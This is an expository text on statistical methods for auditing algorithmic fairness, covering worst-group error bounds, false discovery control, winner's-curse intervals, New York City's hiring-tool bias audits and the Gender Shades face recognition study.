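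With 50 people per group, a test corrected for checking many groups flags a group only if the model misjudges at least 13 of its members, or 26 percent. A group whose true error rate is 20 percent, twice the 10 percent benchmark, reaches that count only 19 percent of the time. A test on a single group named in advance would detect the same difference 56 percent of the time. With 500 people per group, the corrected test would almost always detect a doubled error rate.

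Simultaneous bounds also limit the true worst rate, which must lie between the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit. In the displacement example, the two-sided interval for the large group runs from about 10 to 20 percent, and the interval for a small group measured at 18 percent runs from 5 to 31. The true worst rate is therefore between about 10 and 31 percent. An auditor who looked only at the interval for the observed worst group would have missed the higher lower limit from the large group.

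### Certifying groups with the bootstrap

Bonferroni is wasteful when groups overlap. The results for women, Black women and Black women under 25 tend to rise and fall together, but the correction budgets for each one separately. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take account of the overlap. They work with each group's gap, the difference between its result and a target such as the overall average:

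1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement.
2. For every group, compute how far the new gap lies above the original one.
3. Weight these deviations by group size and record the largest.
4. Repeat several hundred times and take the 95th percentile, t.

The lower limit for a group that makes up a share p of the data is then

measured gap − t × s / p²,

where s is a scaling factor. An upper limit works the same way in the other direction.

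The ordinary bootstrap counts noise twice when estimating the worst-group value. Cherian and Candès avoid this by using the distance between each resampled gap and the measured one, which has about the right spread.

Without the scaling factor s, halving a group's share p quadruples the correction, although the group's standard error rises only by a factor of 1.4. Cherian and Candès therefore make s proportional to p to the power 3/2 for groups above a minimum share, which was 1 percent in their experiments. The correction then grows at the same rate as the standard error as groups get smaller. In one simulation with 1,600 cases, scaling raised the share of good groups that the method could certify from 38 to 74 percent. It also slightly widens the limits for the largest groups.

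To certify that a group's gap is below a tolerance of, say, 5 points, the auditor checks that the upper limit of the gap's confidence interval is below 5. A small group with a wide interval fails this check even if its measured gap is zero, because the data can't rule out a gap of 5 points or more.

The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In tests of nominal 90 percent bounds, all the limits held at once in 81 to 87 percent of trials with 100 to 400 cases, and in 88 to 91 percent with 1,600. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the method on similar simulated data at a nominal 95 percent. Its coverage was 89 to 93 percent, and the shortfall remained with 8,000 cases. Their own method, which measures how far the weights on individual cases would have to shift to make a hypothetical set of gaps exactly true, had coverage of 94 to 95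 percent.

However, Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever their test fails to find a difference from zero, so a model with a real disparity is more likely to pass a smaller audit. In the earlier example where one of 20 groups of 50 has a doubled error rate, such a rule would certify the model about four times in five. *KAISEN* states the opposite principle for its audit of clinical models, that too small a sample is never evidence of no disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the smallest gap that the audit could have detected. Readers who see "no significant difference" can then judge how large a difference might remain.

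### Flagging groups and the COMPAS audit

Certification requires that, with high probability, no certificate is wrong. Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee for flagging badly served groups, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. If that rate is held at 10 percent, about nine in ten flagged groups should really exceed the tolerance.

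Auditors usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor computes a p-value for each group, which is the probability of a result at least as bad if the group's true rate were at the tolerated level. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.10 / K, where K is the number of groups. The procedure flags the last group whose p-value is within its limit and every group ranked before it.

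In the invented example below, K is 20, each group has 50 members, and the tolerated error rate is 10 percent. The 16 groups not shown have at most 6 errors each.

| Rank | Errors | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0032 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 11 | 0.0094 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0245 | 0.020 | No |

Bonferroni at the same 10 percent level would apply the first limit, 0.005, to every group and flag only the first two. The procedure flags one more group because its guarantee is weaker. When no group exceeds the tolerance, every flag is false, so the procedure still limits the chance of raising any flag to 10 percent. It does not correct the flagged groups' measured rates for the winner's curse.

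Cherian and Candès proved that the guarantee holds in large samples for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the model made an error. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the target in advance. When they had to estimate the target in tests on Californian census data, the share of false flags stayed well below 10 percent.

They applied both methods to COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had published records of COMPAS scores and of who reoffended within two years. The audit covered 6,781 people and the groups formed by combining race, sex and age. The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The audit flagged groups whose false positive rate, the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend, was more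 than 5 percentage points above average.

Earlier analyses had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The new audit traced this to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group under 25. An audit by race alone would have missed the role of age.

Northpointe, which created COMPAS, had argued that a fairer test was the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90 percent confidence that this value was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They also flagged three groups whose value was more than 5 points below average: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. The worst-off groups therefore depended on the metric, and an auditor cannot use a statistical correction to decide which metric is the right one.

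*KAISEN* combines the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a permutation test. For each attribute, it shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and recomputes the largest gap between groups each time. If the labels made no difference, the observed largest gap should be similar to the shuffled ones. Comparing a maximum with other maxima accounts for the winner's curse, but a significant result shows only that some groups differ, not which ones.

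A false flag can also be expensive, for instance if it triggers a fine. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore propose one test for declaring a violation and more sensitive ones for early warnings. The first test gives a lower limit for the gap. If the limit is above the tolerance, the audit declares a violation for that group. If it is between zero and the tolerance, the gap is real but may be acceptable. If it is zero, the audit has not shown a gap.

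The early-warning tests are less convincing. With the paper's settings, the more powerful of the two raises a false alarm 12.6 percent of the time when the gap is exactly at the tolerance, and 5 percent of the time when the gap is well inside it. The 5 percent is due to chance, because that part of the test compares two random halves of the same group. An auditor would do better to run the first test with a 12.6 percent false alarm rate. By the paper's formulas, the first test would then catch 44 percent of gaps that exceed the tolerance by one standard error, compared with 38 percent for the early-warning test, and it would almost never raise an alarm when the gap is well inside the tolerance.

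### Intervals for the group that looked worst

Bonferroni adjusts the intervals for all 20 groups, although the report may quote only one. Statisticians have developed intervals for a selected "winner", which in an audit is the observed worst group, but they disagree about what such an interval should guarantee. An unconditional 95 percent interval contains the named group's true value in 95 percent of all audits, whichever group each audit names. A conditional interval must also do so in 95 percent of the audits that name this particular group.

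Neufeld and colleagues show the difference in a simulation with one true winner and many equal losers. Bonferroni intervals at a nominal 90 percent contained the selected candidate's true value 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when the selected candidate was a loser. Uncorrected intervals never contained the true value in those cases. An auditor using Bonferroni is therefore most likely to publish a wrong interval when the report also names the wrong group. Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional guarantees for this reason, though they accept that these can be too demanding.

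The conditional method uses the runner-up's measured rate as a cutoff. If the second-worst group has a measured rate of 16 percent, another group can be named worst only if it measures above 16. The auditor takes the normal distribution for the worst group's measured rate, removes everything below 16, and finds the true rates that would make the observed 18 percent unsurprising. When the runner-up is this close, the interval includes even very low true rates, because a measurement that exceeds 16 by luck will usually exceed it only slightly. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains how Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) deal with these wide intervals using a hybrid method, which first computes simultaneous bounds and then confines the conditional interval to them. The hybrid method keeps the unconditional guarantee but not the conditional one.

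Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, adapt Bonferroni so that groups far from the worst use up little of the permitted error. Let S(r) be the chance that a group's estimate misses by more than r, and let dₖ be the distance from the worst group's measured rate down to group k's. The lower limit of their "zoom correction" lies r below the measured rate, where r solves

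0.05 = Σ S( max( r, (dₖ − r)/3 ) ).

A group with a large dₖ adds almost nothing to the sum, so r can be smaller. The upper limit uses dₖ + r in place of dₖ − r.

The table gives 95 percent intervals for two invented audits of 20 groups. In the close contest, each group has 50 people and a standard error of 4.2 points. The worst measured rate is 18 percent and the next is 16 percent. In the clear case, each group has several hundred people and a standard error of 1.5 points. The worst measured rate is 20 percent, and the other 19 groups all measure 10 percent. The hybrid method uses a tenth of its permitted error for the simultaneous bounds, as in Zrnic and Fithian's experiments.

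| Method | Close contest | Clear worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10 to 26% | 17 to 23% |
| Bonferroni | 5 to 31% | 15 to 25% |
| Zoom correction | 5 to 31% | 15 to 24% |
| Conditional | 0 to 26% | 17 to 23% |
| Hybrid | 3 to 26% | 17 to 23% |

In the close contest, the conditional method's lower limit is about −16 percent, which the table shows as zero. The zoom correction does not improve on Bonferroni there, because it narrows the upper side only if some group lies more than two Bonferroni margins below the worst. Two margins are 25 points here, and the worst group's error rate is only 18 percent. When the worst group stands out, the conditional and hybrid intervals are almost the same as the uncorrected one.

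Zrnic and Fithian prove that the zoom correction's interval also covers the true worst rate, and that every group whose observed rate is within twice the lower margin of the observed worst belongs on a list of candidates for the true worst group. An audit can therefore use this one method to answer all three questions. The list contains all 20 groups in the close contest and one group in the clear case. The basic version suits groups of similar size, and Zrnic and Fithian give an adjusted interval for estimates with unequal standard errors.

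Conditional tests also lose power when another group does nearly as badly as the worst one. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) reduces the conditional test of a winner to a simple rule that declares the worst group significant if its p-value is below the error level times the next smallest p-value. In the flagging example, the two smallest p-values are 0.0010 and 0.0032. At the 10 percent level, the smallest would have to be below 0.00032, so the worst group fails the test, although Bonferroni flags both groups. If none of the other groups had more than 9 errors, the worst group would pass easily. When two groups are badly served, the rule may therefore flag neither, which is a serious defect in a fairness audit.

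*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines a weakness of symmetric intervals. A Bonferroni interval is centred on the worst group's measured rate, which is usually higher than its true rate. The interval therefore has to be wide enough to reach down to the true rate, and it extends just as far upwards, where the true rate is unlikely to be. In the paper's simulations, even the narrowest symmetric interval that could achieve the required coverage was wider than an alternative that used added noise.

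Two methods from 2026 build on the idea of adding noise. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, choose the winner by a weighted lottery that strongly favours the highest results. Because they know the exact odds, they can correct for the selection. The analyst sets a limit on the average loss in the quality of the choice. With 20 groups, measured rates with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and a limit of half that deviation, a group at 18 percent would be about 17 times as likely to be chosen as one at 16 percent. In their main example, the ordinary conditional intervals were almost six times as long as the new ones. The new intervals were also shorter than those from the zoom correction, although they carry the stronger conditional guarantee. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) adds the noise to the p-values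 used to choose the winner.

A random draw partly determines which group the report names, which is a drawback for an audit. A company could repeat the draw until a more convenient group came up, so the auditor would have to fix the random seed in advance.

Bakshi and colleagues suggest choosing the guarantee to fit the question. A report on how badly a model serves the named group needs a conditional guarantee, because readers will act on that group's result. A regulator who tracks the worst rate from year to year, whichever group has it, needs only an unconditional one. For most audits with small groups, simultaneous bounds seem the safer choice. Although wide, they stay valid when two groups are nearly tied and also cover the groups that the headline result leaves out.

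### Naming several candidates

A report can avoid naming the wrong group by listing every group that might be the true worst. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) treats this as finding the lowest or highest of several averages. For each group, the auditor tests the hypothesis that no other group fares worse, and keeps the group on the list unless the test rejects that hypothesis. The list should contain the true worst group in at least 95 percent of audits. Several groups may tie for worst, so the definition of the worst group has to allow for ties. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does so and also permits correlated results, which matters when groups overlap or when an auditor sends the same prompts for every group.

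A simple version compares every pair of groups. It removes group k from the list if some other group j satisfies

Yⱼ − Yₖ > 2.79 × √( σⱼ² + σₖ² ).

The 2.79 comes from dividing a 5 percent chance of error among the 19 comparisons that could wrongly remove the true worst group. In the displacement example, with the large group measured at 15 percent, a small group drops off the list only if its measured rate is more than 12.8 points lower. That happens only if the model misjudged at most one of the group's 50 members, which has about a 3 percent chance, so the list will usually contain 19 or 20 of the 20 groups.

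Proving which group is worst takes far more data than guessing correctly. With 600 people in each group, the true worst group has the highest measured rate about 95 percent of the time, but a simple test would still fail to rule out about half of the other groups. With 2,000 people per group, fewer than one other group would remain on average. More refined tests can rule out somewhat more groups.

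Confidence sets for ranks show the plausible ranks of every group, not only the worst. *csranks* (2024), an R package, implements a method by Mogstad and colleagues. It computes simultaneous intervals for the differences between one group and all the others, then counts how many groups are clearly worse and how many are clearly better. If 3 of 20 groups are clearly worse than group k and 10 are clearly better, group k's rank from the worst is between 4 and 10. The package can also build a confidence set for the best few groups, or for the worst few if the order of the results is reversed. This suits a company with the budget to investigate five groups.

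These rank sets rely on large samples. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives versions that are valid at any sample size for data in which each observation falls into exactly one category, such as votes for parties. Counts of the people in an image generator's pictures have this form if each picture shows one person from one group. The result does not apply directly to a classifier's error rates, because these are measured separately in each group.

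A list of 19 candidates is a valid audit result because it is what the data support, and the auditor can print it beside each group's measured rate and size. In the next round of testing, people from groups no longer on the list can help to identify the worst group only as a comparison, so the remaining budget can go to the candidates. The final list keeps its guarantee if the auditor plans this second round from the start and reserves part of the permitted error for it. A company may not need to narrow the list to one group, since it can start fixing the model for three candidates without knowing which is worst.

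## Judging published audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers to publish group tables like the invented ones in earlier sections. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

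### The required calculations

*Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, requires the auditor of a tool that selects applicants to report the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each of the 14 combinations of sex and race. A full audit therefore has 23 impact ratios. It does not have to cover age or disability.

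If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group's members who score above the median for all applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object that employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but only 20 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other reach an employer's cut-off for an interview. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

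The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. Readers usually apply the four-fifths (0.8) rule, which comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has described it as "merely a rule of thumb". Whether a ratio falls above or below 0.8 does not settle whether there is discrimination.

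The EEOC may soon rescind the federal guidelines. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The Justice Department announced that the office believed the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. New York's audits don't depend on the guidelines, because the city's rules define the impact ratio, but readers would lose the official source of the 0.8 benchmark.

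### The city's résumé-screening example

In the rules' worked example, a tool that screens résumés selected 1,222 of 2,571 applicants, or 47.5 percent. White men had the highest selection rate among the 14 combined groups, so they are the reference group. The table shows white men and the five groups with the lowest ratios.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
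| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 | – |
| Hispanic men | 90 of 205 | 43.9% | 0.841 | 1.9 |
| Hispanic women | 82 of 190 | 43.2% | 0.827 | 2.1 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men | 37 of 87 | 42.5% | 0.815 | 1.6 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 | 2.5 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 | 0.9 |

The last column is not in the rules. It measures how strong the evidence is that a group's true selection rate is lower than white men's:

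z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the rate for both groups together. For a single comparison planned in advance, a z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

With a threshold of 0.8, the tool passes on its average impact ratio but fails on its worst-group ratio. The average, weighted by group size, is the overall selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, 47.5/52.2, or 0.91. The worst ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, the only one of the 14 below the threshold.

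That one failure is for a group of only 17 people, and the 95 percent interval for their selection rate runs from about 22 to 64 percent. Their true rate could therefore be less than half that of white men or well above it. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also leave the group out, because it makes up less than 2 percent of the applicants, and every remaining ratio would then be above 0.8.

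Black men pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.806, but the evidence that they fare worse than white men (z = 2.5) is much stronger than the evidence for the group of 17 women that fails the rule (z = 0.9). An auditor who used only the four-fifths rule would investigate the result for the 17 women and ignore the one for the 226 Black men. Even the result for Black men is inconclusive, because a Bonferroni correction for 13 comparisons with white men raises the required z to about 2.9. The example includes 638 Black and white men. By the sample size formula of Singh and colleagues, a corrected test would need about 1,330, in nearly equal numbers, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this large.

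Combining men and women gives slightly stronger evidence. The tool selected 43.6 percent of Black applicants and 51.7 percent of white applicants, a difference with a z-score of 2.62. This is just below 2.64, the threshold after correcting for six comparisons between racial groups.

The four-fifths rule is a poor test for a table with groups this small. If the tool had the same true selection rate of 47.5 percent for all 14 groups, at least one measured ratio would fall below 0.8 more than 90 percent of the time. Without the three groups that are each under 2 percent of the data, this would happen about two-thirds of the time. A single test for any difference among the 14 groups gives a p-value of about 0.26, so differences at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the true rates were equal.

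The city's example also contains an error. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, for a ratio of 0.97. Its table of combined groups lists only 395, 172 of them selected, which would make the ratio 0.84. The 13 extra applicants in the first table cannot account for its 32 extra selections. Gerchick and colleagues found similar problems in real audits, where some selection rates did not match the counts in the same table. Readers should therefore recalculate the ratios before interpreting them.

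### The 2 percent exclusion

An auditor who leaves out a category with less than 2 percent of the data must still publish the reason, the number of applicants in the category and its selection rate. Readers can then calculate the missing ratio, but it doesn't appear in the list of ratios that people check against 0.8.

In the audits they collected, Wright and colleagues found that employers had used this exclusion to omit 20 percent of the impact ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024) compares the limit with census figures for New York. If an employer's applicants mirrored the city's population, six of the 14 combined groups would fall below the 2 percent limit. These include women of two or more races, who number about 129,000 but make up 1.8 percent of the city's population.

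Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing company, want the city to abolish the exclusion because it allows auditors to omit the people the law is meant to protect. The city had adopted it because ratios for very small groups can be misleading. Both concerns are valid, but the limit, like size weighting, is flawed because it depends on a group's share of the data rather than its number of members. In an audit of 80,000 applicants, an auditor can exclude a group of as many as 1,599 people, even though the selection rate of a group that size can be measured to within about 2.5 percentage points. In an audit of 168 applicants, the auditor must include a group of four because it makes up 2.4 percent of the data.

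### A reference group of four people

The city's other worked example, the audit with a group of four, covers a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic men (12 of 16) and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (3 of 4) share the highest scoring rate among the combined groups, 75 percent. Ten of the 14 groups have ratios below 0.8, and the lowest is 0.33, for Asian women.

The reference group's rate is the denominator of every ratio, so its sampling error affects all of them. The next table shows what happens when a few people in the two leading groups get different results and everyone else's stay the same.

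| Change | Highest rate | Ratio for a group at 50% | Groups below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.67 | 10 of 14 |
| One more Pacific Islander man above the median | 100% | 0.50 | 13 of 14 |
| Two fewer Hispanic men and one fewer Pacific Islander man above it | 62.5% | 0.80 | 3 of 14 |

The number of failing groups falls from ten to three even though nobody in the seven groups that now pass did better. Those seven pass because three men in other groups got lower scores.

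The winner's curse also usually makes the reference group's rate too high and the other groups' ratios too low. Averaging the ratios does not remove the problem. By definition, about half of all applicants score above the median, so for any scoring tool the population-weighted average ratio is roughly 50 percent divided by the highest rate. In this example it is 0.67, however the other groups' results vary.

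Together, the 168 scores give no good evidence of unequal treatment. Differences at least as large would arise by chance about half the time if every group had the same true scoring rate. An auditor could get steadier ratios by comparing each group with everyone else, or with a large reference group named in advance. The city's definition does not allow this for the required ratios, but auditors can publish the steadier ratios alongside them.

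### Averaging over employers

Employers may use an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool. Pfizer did this for the assessments it buys from the vendor HireVue. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023) covers applicants throughout the United States in 2021 and 2022. The tool sorts applicants into three tiers, and Pfizer counts the top two as a pass.

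DCI calculated impact ratios for each employer separately and then took their geometric mean. If a group's ratio were 0.6 at one employer and 1.1 at the other, the published figure would be

√(0.6 × 1.1) = 0.81.

A reader would see a group pass the four-fifths rule even though it fares very badly at one of the two employers. The report does not show which ratios came from Pfizer. An average over employers can therefore hide a bad result, just as an average over groups can.

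DCI had a sound reason not to merge applicants into one pool. Suppose one employer passes 80 percent of applicants from every group and another passes 20 percent. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply to the first employer and 80 of 100 Black applicants apply to the second, with the rest of each group applying to the other employer, the merged pass rates are 68 and 32 percent. The ratio would be 0.47, although each employer treats the two groups equally. Calculating the ratio separately for each employer avoids this false gap. The auditor could then publish the lowest ratio at any employer, or the range of ratios, beside the average without naming the employers.

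The report also drops small groups at each employer before averaging. To be included, a group must make up at least 2 percent of that employer's applicants and have at least three people who passed and three who did not. This last condition can remove the results that an audit is meant to find. If an employer's tool passed only two of 30 Black women, DCI would treat the data as insufficient and leave that result out of the average.

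These exclusions affect a noticeable number of people. For a test of adaptability, the table by race includes 300 applicants of two or more races, but the table by race and gender includes only 99 men and 63 women from that group, leaving 138 missing. The 107 applicants of unknown gender can explain at most part of that gap. The two Indigenous categories show 0 applicants in both tables, which may only mean that they were too small at every employer to be included.

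The choice of reference group raises the lowest ratios too. DCI used the same reference group for all employers and chose it partly by how many employers had enough data on it, so it was not always the group with the highest rate. For a test of agreeableness, the reference group was Black women, Asian women had a ratio of 1.22, and the lowest ratio for any combined group was 0.87. The city's definition would make Asian women the reference group. Dividing every ratio by 1.22 makes that change and gives about 0.77 for Black men and 0.71 for women of two or more races. This conversion is exact only if the same employers contributed to each figure, but the published selection rates also give both groups ratios below 0.8. Both groups are fairly small, with 137 and 52 people, so the new ratios are also uncertain.

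DCI notes that some of the city's requirements don't match current professional practice, and that it followed them only to comply with the law. Gerchick and colleagues found what seem to be the same HireVue results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens and Burlington. Treating these reports as separate audits would count the same evidence several times.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found missing data of this kind in 83 percent of audits. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data.

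To show how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have. If a group has n known members, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants have unknown characteristics, its rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all x people belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the highest selection rate of any group gives the limits for the impact ratio.

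The city's résumé-screening example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. Black men's selection rate could therefore be anywhere from 95/476 to 345/476, and their impact ratio from 0.38 to 1.39. Among the real audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8.

These limits are extreme because the missing applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. The share of ratios with a lower limit below 0.8 then fell to 28 percent. In the city's example, about 22 of the 250 missing applicants would be Black men, and the ratio for Black men would lie between 0.73 and 0.90. Nine of the 14 groups could still have ratios below 0.8, although the missing applicants are only 9 percent of the total. The milder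 assumption may also be wrong, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

An auditor can narrow the limits by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it selected 120 of the 250, the selection rate for Black men would be lowest, at 95/356, if the only Black men among the unknown applicants were the 130 it rejected, and highest, at 215/346, if they were the 120 it selected. The limits on their ratio would narrow from 0.38–1.39 to 0.51–1.19 without anyone learning another applicant's race.

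### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for racial groups or for combinations of race and sex, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them.

Wright and colleagues found far fewer problems in an earlier, smaller sample. In autumn 2023, they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students found 18 reports, of which 13 were unique, with 386 impact ratios in total. Wright and colleagues report that 96 percent of results were above 0.8, but they also count only nine ratios below 0.8, which would make the share nearly 98 percent.

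Much of the contrast between 53 and 96 percent arises because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio, while Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, about 61 percent of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²³). Low ratios probably cluster in certain audits, which would reduce that figure. The two papers also cover different employers and periods, so they don't show that hiring tools became less fair between 2023 and 2024.

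Both collections probably make hiring tools look better than they are, because employers have some control over what the public sees. The law applies only if the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgment, and employers decide whether their own tools meet this definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If an employer has posted no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law or has no tool that the law covers, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

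An employer that finds a low ratio also has a reason to keep it private, since someone could use it to sue for discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. This evidence suggests that some employers withhold unfavorable audits, but nobody can measure how many audits are missing.

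Some published audits contain little information about the tool in use. The law permits test data when an employer lacks enough historical data, and 16 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another audit had equal selection rates for every group. Such results may be unrelated to how real applicants fare, even though they would look excellent in a summary table.

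A high selection rate can be bad for applicants. Two tools in the collection looked for signs of cheating on coding tests, so being selected meant being flagged for possible cheating. For a tool like this, the group with an impact ratio of 1 is the worst off, and a group with a ratio of 0.5 is flagged half as often.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems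 in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department.

The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement, which would lead more companies to publish audits and could correct errors in the required calculations. Small groups would still be hard to judge, because an audit can follow every rule and still contain a ratio that depends on one person.

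### An audit with large groups

The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) published an audit with enough data to avoid the problem of small samples. An independent auditor completed it in May 2026 using 95,715 records of applications to PwC. PwC had not yet deployed the tool and does not concede that the law applies.

| Group | Applications | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 86.2% | 1.00 |
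| White | 24,464 | 86.2% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 6,550 | 83.2% | 0.97 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6,674 | 80.3% | 0.93 |
| Asian | 41,715 | 70.3% | 0.81 |

Every ratio is above 0.8, including those for groups combining race and sex, where the lowest is 0.81 for both Asian men and Asian women. But the selection rate for Asian applicants is 16 percentage points lower than for white applicants, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If the rates had been equal, about 6,600 more applications from Asian candidates would have passed. In the city's résumé-screening example, one more selection would have brought the failing group above 0.8.

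The ratio of Asian women's selection rate to white men's looks mild partly because most applications passed. Asian women were rejected more than twice as often as white men, at 30 percent compared with 13.4 percent. White men had the highest selection rate, 86.6 percent, so a group falls below four fifths of that rate only if its own is under 69.3 percent. Asian women's rate was 70.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for their ratio runs from about 0.799 to 0.817, so even with 17,531 applications it is not quite certain that the true ratio is above 0.8.

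In this audit, the worst-off group is also the largest, with half of all applications. Weighting by size therefore gives a lower average impact ratio (0.90) than counting the five racial groups equally (0.94). An unweighted average usually makes poor results for minorities more visible, but here it makes the overall result look better.

The published table has no data on the two Indigenous categories, and PwC left out applications with unknown sex or race without stating how many there were. The totals imply that more than 5,000 applications with a known sex had no known race. Readers also can't tell from the table what caused the gap for Asian applicants. If Asian applicants applied more often for jobs with stricter requirements, their overall ratio could be low even if the tool treated applicants for each job equally. PwC could check this by having the auditor calculate separate ratios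 for each type of job.

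## Judging face recognition tests

New York City required every auditor of hiring tools to use the same formula, while official testers of face recognition software have debated which formula to use. Face recognition also offers clear examples where averages and worst-group values lead to different conclusions.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The table gives the error rates from spring 2017.

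| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's program misjudged 6 percent of people overall but about one in five darker-skinned women. The other two programs misjudged more than one in three darker-skinned women. The 6 percent error rate reported for Face++ on lighter-skinned women is doubtful, because the paper's totals imply a rate near 10 percent.

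Small samples do not explain these worst-group values. The 95 percent confidence interval for Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women is 16 to 26 percent, far above the 6 percent error rate for the next-worst group. Image quality differed between parliaments, so Buolamwini and Gebru also examined the 437 South African members separately. Among these members, Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women.

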